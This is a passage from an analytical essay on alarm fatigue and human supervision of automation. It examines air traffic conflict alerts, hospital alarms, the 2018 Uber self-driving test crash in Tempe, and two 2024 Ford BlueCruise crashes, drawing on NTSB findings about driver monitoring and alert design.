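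The exception is conflicts that are hard to picture from the display, where controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts. This is worrying because controllers most need the warning in these conflicts. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the alert software needed no substantial changes, apart from possible improvements for these conflicts. Allendoerfer's team thought the FAA should make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because so many interruptions add to controllers' work and might make them respond poorly to a real alert.

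The absence of a cry-wolf effect is also less certain than the number of alerts suggests. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, compares only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Even at the worst facility, the share of alerts that were false was much smaller than the share of hospital alarms that needed no action. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case in West African airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. These alerts came over 11 months, about one a day, so controllers had little reason to trust them but were not overwhelmed by them.

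### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In an analysis published before its final report, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), said one controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and its helicopters. According to a presentation to the NTSB's January 2026 meeting, the first conflict alert came 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart.

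The Washington Times (2026) reports that the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue a formal safety alert. It also reports nearly half a dozen conflict alerts that evening. A nurse hears far more than that in an hour, so the number of alerts alone would hardly have worn him out.

The airport's usual practice may have made the alerts less informative. Controllers there often used visual separation, in which pilots keep their own distance from aircraft they can see. Aircraft can then come close enough to trigger an alert even when everything is going as planned. The controller's display may look much the same if the pilots are watching the wrong aircraft, as investigators thought the helicopter crew may have been. Controllers are then much less able to judge a conflict for themselves, an advantage they had in the cruising-traffic study.

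One accident cannot establish whether earlier alerts affected the controller's response. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists causes including the tower's high workload, over-reliance on visual separation, and a helicopter route too close to the approach path. The NTSB's recommendations to the FAA included changes to conflict alert systems, according to the aviation news site AVweb.

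### Reducing the number of alarms

Many hospital alarms end before anyone could respond. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). If the monitors had waited half a minute before sounding, staff would have heard only about one in eight. However, each remaining alarm would have come half a minute later. That delay matters little if nurses usually take ten minutes to respond, but it could matter a great deal in the few emergencies they answer at once. A designer could delay alarms for mild deviations and sound them immediately for the most dangerous ones.

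Removing alerts can improve the response rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They still accept the same seven, but now out of 50, so the override rate falls to 86%. The pharmacists have 50 fewer interruptions, which is worthwhile, but they may be paying no more attention to the alerts that remain. To detect a change in behaviour, researchers would have to compare responses to alerts that were present both before and after the removal.

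Teaching staff to manage alarms has had a modest effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. These figures don't measure whether patients were safer as a result.

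Newer proposals have the same gap. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes graded alerts, a requirement to justify overriding serious ones, and software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and suppresses them. All three had been feasible in single-site studies. The last is risky because the software would hide any important alert that a doctor habitually ignores. Allendoerfer's team suggested a safer form of suppression for controllers, which works like a snooze button and brings the alert back if the situation meets further criteria. A drug alert could similarly return only when the dose or the patient's condition changes.

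New monitoring equipment may add to the load. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four mixed effects. Some staff had turned alarms off because they could not keep up with them.

It is hard to find out whether fewer alarms make patients safer, because serious harm from a missed alarm is rare. If it happened to one patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a programme that halved the rate. The San Francisco units would need 17 years to treat enough patients. A smaller trial could easily find no difference in deaths even if the programme worked, or fail to detect that wider alarm limits had delayed treatment for a few patients.

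### Field data and laboratory experiments

Some workplace conditions are very hard to reproduce in experiments. On the children's ward, about one alarm in 100 was actionable. At that rate, a participant who heard 100 alarms in a session would probably hear one or two actionable ones, and could not gain a nurse's years of experience with such alarms. Nurses and controllers also have information that participants in laboratory studies often lack, and the filming and the aircraft tracks suggest that they use it to respond selectively.

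The disadvantage is that nobody assigned the alarms at random. A patient with many alarms may be sicker, a clinician with many reminders may have declined earlier ones, and a centre with many false alerts may have more complicated traffic. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences researchers have measured. For instance, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. They could only guess that an unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients was responsible.

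A hospital could test whether unnecessary alarms slow nurses' responses to serious ones by randomly assigning some patients' monitors a short delay for mild deviations, while leaving the serious alarms unchanged for everyone. If nurses then answered serious alarms sooner in the group with fewer unnecessary ones, differences between patients would be an unlikely explanation. The trial would need far fewer patients than one that counted deaths, because every serious alarm would provide a response time.

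## The Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a pedestrian. The car gave its operator no warning of a hazard until a fifth of a second before the impact. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk, and died at the scene. She was the first person to die in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

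The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving on an 11.2-mile mapped loop. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed, because it was still under development. Her duties were much like those of a driver using Level 2 automation, although Uber hoped to eventually remove the operator. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and video of Vasquez.

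### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
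| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Moving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle in the next lane would continue in that lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

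Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians did this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorized dummies that moved into the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and that plan no longer worked.

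### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second without braking or alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could have made the car brake violently for no reason. In Tempe, the delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

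After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, leaving any harder braking to the operator. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the delay would probably not have saved her by itself. If braking could increase by only 5 m/s³, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact.

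The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

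Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### What the operator was doing

The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes in total, and Vasquez had spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. A car at 45 miles an hour covers a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five.

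Vasquez's account with a video service had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., before she left Uber's site. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera did not show the phone in use, and the streaming records prove only that the show was playing, but her eyes were off the road whether she was watching the show or looking at the messaging program.

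The show was already playing when the drive began, and Vasquez was checking the road too little from the start. This is closer to complacency than to a vigilance decrement. Like the second-best drone operator, she kept switching her attention away and back, but a driver who does this may notice a pedestrian too late, whereas the drone operator's button kept blinking until it was noticed.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just entered the lane to its left. Investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

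This seems too strict. It allows about two seconds for braking because the car would need 2.1 seconds to stop, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is about 70 feet at 44 miles an hour with the braking that police measured on that road. The car would cover 70 feet in 1.1 seconds without braking. A driver could therefore start braking as late as 1.1 seconds before the expected impact, and would have nearly three seconds to respond after leaving the curve. Vasquez looked up with only about one second left, which was too late on either calculation.

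### An alert that came too late to obey

Vasquez looked up at the road about 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded, so the alert did not draw her attention there. She began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert. That is very fast for a response to a sound, so she was probably reacting to the sight of Herzberg.

The crash provides no evidence about whether the operator would comply with a warning. A warning tests compliance only if it comes early enough for obeying it to improve the outcome. Stopping the Volvo required at least 1.1 seconds of braking, plus time to react. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only 12 feet from Herzberg, so the car would have hit her even if the operator had obeyed it.

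The crash tested reliance in the same way as the 1993 flight simulation. The car gave no warning for more than five seconds after its radar detected Herzberg, and Vasquez did not check the road for herself in time.

Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes the investigators' preliminary statement that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The final report describes a late alert, which was little more use than no alert to an operator who needed time to act.

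About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its software was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. A single routine alert is weak evidence of how she responded to warnings, but if three seconds was typical for her, Volvo's collision warning would have come too late without the automatic braking that went with it.

### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to note unusual events and software mistakes. In September and October of that year, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

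The lone operator had to keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the software, and record events with one or two touches on the tablet. Recording an event meant looking away from the road, which made a demanding job harder. It did not cause the crash, since Vasquez had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes.

A second operator would not necessarily have spotted Herzberg, since working in pairs did not help in Skitka's experiment. But investigators also thought the second operator served to remind the first of their duties. A colleague sitting beside Vasquez would probably have noticed a television show, and she might not have played one with someone there.

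The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought those 73 successful trips were why she felt able to look at her phone. Some of those trips may have been eventful, though. Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* quotes a New York Times report that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California.

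At 13 miles per intervention, an operator would have to step in almost once per lap. If that was Vasquez's experience, she regularly saw evidence that the software needed watching. Perhaps most of its failures were minor, and operators learned that little would happen if they responded late. In the flight simulation, people whose computer was consistently unreliable also seem to have missed many of its failures.

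Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom used them to check whether operators were paying attention. Supervisors usually looked at recordings only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. With so few checks, nobody could tell how many other operators were using their phones.

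Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

### Pressure to cover distance

Two former backup drivers told CityLab (2018) that they had to stay alert through long hours with little stimulus while Uber tried to accumulate mileage. Documents and sources cited in the New York Times report also describe pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress senior executives. According to Fortune (2018), five days before the crash a manager named Miller warned executives about safety problems, including backup drivers who seemed poorly vetted or trained.

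This is weak evidence that operators themselves had an incentive to cover more distance. None of these accounts describes an individual mileage target or pay by the mile. Vasquez's reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. She also could not finish sooner by paying less attention, because the software set the speed.

Any pressure more likely affected the operator through staffing, since the same staff could take out twice as many cars if each person worked alone. Long hours do not explain her behaviour that night, because she had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

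### The official findings and what changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who put more emphasis on Uber and called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of its decisions.

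Uber stopped public-road testing the next day and resumed it nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and let the software brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, it started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber made these changes knowing what had gone wrong, so the simulation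 does not show how the software would handle a different unexpected situation.

In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its findings, Arizona prosecutors announced that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

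### Blaming the operator or the job

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber's rule against phones was clear. Nothing about the job forced her to play a television show or look at messages. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone, and said that such a crash was bound to happen eventually.

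In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green argues that Tempe police wrongly judged Vasquez by the standards of ordinary drivers, because people who supervise automation respond more slowly. In one simulator study he cites, drivers in manual control took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle pulling out, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. He concludes that Vasquez would probably have hit Herzberg even if she had been looking ahead.

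Green's figures do not establish this. An operator who took 2.4 seconds to respond after the car left the curve would have started braking 1.5 seconds before the expected impact. That is too late by the investigators' calculation but early enough by the stopping distance. Even braking too late to stop could have made the impact less severe. The response might have been slower at night, but Green accepts that looking at the road would have improved the odds. His evidence is also about people who watch the road and respond slowly, which Vasquez did not do.

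There is better evidence that Uber should have expected operators to look away. The drone operators Hart studied were allowed their phones and were often distracted. Uber had already caught 18 of its own operators using their phones. A test driver at another company, Waymo, crashed after falling asleep, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*.

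Uber could predict that some operator would break the rule, though not which one. The company had 254 operators in Tempe, so if 99% of them always watched the road, two or three did not, and Uber had no dependable way to find them. None of this means that Vasquez could not have obeyed the rule.

On Visual Expert, Green says that the board contradicted its own analysis by accepting that people monitor automation badly and then naming the operator's failure as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, because a typical lapse can still be the immediate cause of a crash. The board's reports do not assign fault or legal liability. Still, ranking the operator's lapse above the company's failures may draw attention away from the measures most likely to prevent another crash. Uber had dismissed nine operators for using phones before Herzberg died, but only after her death added a chime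 for operators who looked away.

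## Ford BlueCruise crashes and reminders to watch the road

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, which did not respond when its operator kept looking down, BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera and issues a reminder when the driver looks away for too long. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour, in crashes eight days apart that killed three people in total. Both drivers had received a reminder less than 30 seconds before impact, and BlueCruise rated both of them attentive in the last five seconds.

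### How BlueCruise checks where the driver is looking

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) is the fullest account of BlueCruise and the crashes. A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, instrument panel, console screen or footwell, and only gaze at the windshield counts as watching the road.

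When the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, a message appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, only the message appears at first, and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 miles an hour or to a complete stop.

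The weakness is in how the timer resets. A single reading of the driver's eyes on the windshield, lasting 0.2 seconds, starts the five seconds again. If a driver may look away for $T$ seconds and a look ahead of $r$ seconds resets the timer, the largest share of the time that the driver can spend looking away without a reminder is

$$\frac{T}{T+r}.$$

For BlueCruise this is 5/5.2, or about 96%. Changing the two numbers has very different effects.

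| Time allowed looking away | Look ahead that resets the timer | Most time a driver can look away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.2 s | 96% |
| 3 s | 0.2 s | 94% |
| 5 s | 2 s | 71% |
| 3 s | 2 s | 60% |

A shorter limit on looking away still helps, because a car at 75 miles an hour covers 550 feet in five seconds. But it does little to prevent repeated glances away from the road unless the driver also has to look ahead for longer between them.

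A fifth of a second is probably too short to see much. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which half of the driving scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to judge the scenes with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed almost half a second. In a later study, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers given a brief look missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A driver on an empty highway at night has even less reason to expect a hazard.

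### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving his Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, with BlueCruise holding it at about 75 miles an hour. He was following directions on the console screen to a charging station when the car hit a Honda CR-V stopped in his lane. The CR-V's driver died in the crash. His blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver intoxicated, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

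The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, away. If the Ford could brake at 1 g, the figure the NTSB uses for similar cars on a dry road, it needed about 190 feet to stop, a distance it covered in 1.7 seconds at the speed it was going. An attentive driver would therefore have had about ten seconds to notice the Honda and start braking. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

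BlueCruise reminded the man to watch the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. At the second reminder, the Honda was visible nearly 900 feet ahead, which left plenty of time to stop, unlike the alert in Tempe. He evidently looked up, since looking up ends the alert, but by the last five seconds he was looking mostly at the console again.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long |
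|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Console | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 | Console | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 | Console | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, in three glances, and each glance reset the timer. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the console lasted more than two seconds, the maximum in federal guidelines for the design of in-car screens.

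Only the first of the three glances came early enough for him to stop, and it left him 1.9 seconds to recognise that the Honda was stationary and brake. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. Those who had looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. So even if he had noticed the Honda during that first glance, he would barely have had time to stop, though he might have steered around it or hit it more slowly.

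The NTSB also calculates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. It gets this range by adding five or eight seconds for each reminder to the four seconds in the table. But the first reminder came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the 30 seconds began. The recorded looks within that period add up to about 10 to 13 seconds. The total could be higher, because the available data do not show where he looked between the reminders.

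The camera took one photograph, two seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye seems closed and his right eye partly open. The gaze data indicate that he was looking at the console at that moment, and looking down at a screen lowers the eyelids. His eyes might also have looked this way if he was falling asleep, which BlueCruise's camera system was not designed to detect, but investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

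According to Ford's notes, the driver later said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, because he had looked up three times in five seconds. His checks were too short for him to learn anything from them, though he was not complacent in the sense of checking too rarely.

The NTSB attributes the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. This is an inference, since drivers who steer for themselves also look at navigation screens. But a driver steering by hand could not easily have looked away for four seconds out of five. This driver had also received two reminders within half a minute.

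### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95, in a work zone where the speed limit dropped from 55 to 45 miles an hour. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 miles an hour. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

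The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08 for presuming impairment. She had also used cannabis, but its effect on her is hard to determine because nobody recorded when the hospital or police took the sample. Twenty-six seconds before impact, BlueCruise reminded her to watch the road. Three seconds later it registered her eyes as back on the road, and throughout the last five seconds it placed her gaze on the windshield with high confidence.

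A photograph from two seconds before impact shows the driver's forearms on the steering wheel and, in her left hand, part of a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone. Investigators tested whether someone could look at a phone in that position without triggering a reminder. They put a man in a matching posture in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility and had him look at several markers and at a phone held above the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whenever he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

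The camera measures which way the driver's eyes point and cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windshield. A driver looking at a phone there faces almost the same way as one looking at the road, so a more accurate eye tracker might not distinguish the two. The system would need to detect the phone, or detect that the eyes were focused nearby or moving as they do when someone reads.

The test shows only that she could have used a phone undetected. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. She may have been looking at the road and failed to react because of the alcohol. The NTSB calls phone use likely, which seems fair given the photograph, but a monitor that recognised phones might not have saved the two men.

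Whichever explanation is right, the driver's speed reduced the time she had to react. On that curve the Elantra could have been visible from 524 feet, about five seconds away at 71 miles an hour. After allowing for braking, she had roughly 3.4 seconds to notice it and react. At the speed limit she would have had 6.9 seconds. Both figures assume a clear view, but another car had just swerved out of the lane in front of her and may have hidden the Elantra until late.

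### Why neither car braked

Both Fords had a forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and cruise control that slows for traffic. In the San Antonio crash, none of these systems is known to have reacted. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before the crash, and investigators could not tell whether the driver received it.

Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking also requires high confidence from the camera and radar together. In the Philadelphia crash, the combined sensors first registered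 the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale from zero to five.

The base-rate problem helps to explain why Ford accepted that its system would miss some stationary cars at high speed, whereas fail-safe designs tolerate false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the stationary objects the radar detects ahead is a car in the lane. A system that braked for every such car, and for only one in 1,000 of the other objects, would still brake unnecessarily about ten times for each real car. Ford described its approach as "consistent with the industry".

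The driver therefore has to respond to stationary cars, but may not know this. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but not that it won't respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A driver can go thousands of miles with the car slowing smoothly behind moving traffic, never meet a car stopped in the lane, and reasonably assume that the system would handle that too. The San Antonio owner had driven nearly 12,000 miles in his Mach-E.

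Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar braking systems to respond in conditions like those of the two crashes. A US federal standard issued in May 2024 will require new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, including at night, and to at least begin emergency braking at speeds up to 90. Most new cars must comply by September 2029.

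The NTSB applies this to the San Antonio crash and calculates that a car travelling at 74 miles an hour would hit the obstacle at about 39 if it braked as early as one that just manages to stop from 62. It cites crash data in which the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision falls from roughly 76% at 74 miles an hour to less than 1% at 39. This fits Bainbridge's advice to use a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. But the standard doesn't guarantee such a result, because it doesn't specify how much a car must slow down when it is travelling faster than 62.

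### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules for carmakers, so it addressed its recommendations to Ford and to federal agencies. It asked Ford to make its system warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, to require the same of every new car capable of Level 2 automation.

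It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers can currently turn it off. Neither of these drivers had turned it off, so the change would not have prevented either crash.

The recommendation on speed is more relevant to the Philadelphia crash. Ford's cars have an optional cruise control mode that reads speed limits, and drivers can set this mode to allow up to 20 miles an hour over the limit. BlueCruise works without it, and the Philadelphia car was going 27 over, so the mode was evidently not in use. At its most permissive setting, the mode would have held the car to 65. That is still very fast for a work zone, but Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles only above that speed. The NTSB wants tighter tolerances that take account of the road and what the car can detect.

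The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, received a request for general guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. BlueCruise allows speeds of up to 80 miles an hour in hands-free mode and 113 with hands on the wheel. "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, said in a statement (NTSB, 2026).

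### What reminders change

Reminders do get drivers to look up. Both Ford drivers did so within seconds, which is much better than the response to most hospital alarms. One reason is that if a driver ignores a reminder, the noise gets worse and the car eventually slows down, whereas a nurse who ignores a false alarm usually suffers no consequence.

Unlike the collision warnings in the dashcam experiments, however, a reminder sounds when the driver has looked away for too long, whether or not there is anything ahead. Drivers who look up will nearly always find a clear road, so they learn that they need only look up long enough for the camera to register it, which takes 0.2 seconds in a Mach-E.

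Studies of drivers over longer periods suggest that they do adapt in this way. *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. University researchers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, ran the study. The NTSB reports that the drivers received a first warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 miles an hour. Over the weeks, they let fewer of these warnings escalate. They had learned how the system worked, but had not necessarily learned to watch the road, and the frequency of the warnings suggests that many drivers treated them as routine prompts.

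Even drivers who keep their eyes on the road may not respond to a hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive cars with very reliable automation on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of them still crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. Some saw it and expected the car to deal with it. This is a serious problem for any system that judges attention by gaze, because drivers can rely too much on automation even while watching the road.

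A reminder can correct a driver who has turned to a phone, but it helps less when the driver has been watching the road steadily and is tired of it, like the drivers in the 40-minute experiment.

It is uncertain whether stricter reminders would have helped the San Antonio driver. With a three-second limit, his second reminder would have come at least two seconds sooner, about ten seconds before impact instead of eight, but eight seconds was already enough time. If he had also needed to look ahead for two full seconds to reset the timer, his glances in the last five seconds would not have counted. A new reminder would then have come at least two seconds before impact, probably too late for him to stop but perhaps early enough to make the crash less severe. The better argument for the stricter rule is that it would have constantly interrupted him if he had driven like this for long, and he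 might have given up looking at the map or turned BlueCruise off.

Stricter rules produce more reminders when nothing is wrong. Drivers also take their eyes off the road ahead to check a mirror or look over a shoulder before changing lanes. If these glances trigger reminders, drivers may come to see the reminders as a nuisance, as doctors do with repeated drug alerts. But unlike nurses and doctors, drivers can prevent most of their warnings by watching the road.

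Ford could find out which rule works best by giving different reset times to otherwise identical cars and comparing how long drivers look away. Software sets the timing, and the company already collects gaze and reminder data from a random selection of its cars. It should also compare how quickly drivers brake for slowing traffic, because a rule could easily get them to watch the road more without making them respond faster.

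Some researchers have tried to keep drivers involved by changing the steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) studied systems that yield more easily to the driver's own movements. The car follows the middle of the lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, presumably because they can feel that they have to help steer. Conversely, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later system that could steer for longer without a break than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. However, less precise steering may be hard to sell, and it cannot help in a car designed for driving with no hands on the wheel.

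### Crash rates with and without Level 2 systems

In *Convenience or Safety System?*, an IIHS study, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had a Level 2 system with the same or similar cars that had only crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates after she allowed for differences such as headlight quality. Their rates should have been lower if the systems prevented more crashes through steady steering than they caused through inattention. The NTSB takes the result as evidence that the systems are a convenience and not a safety feature.

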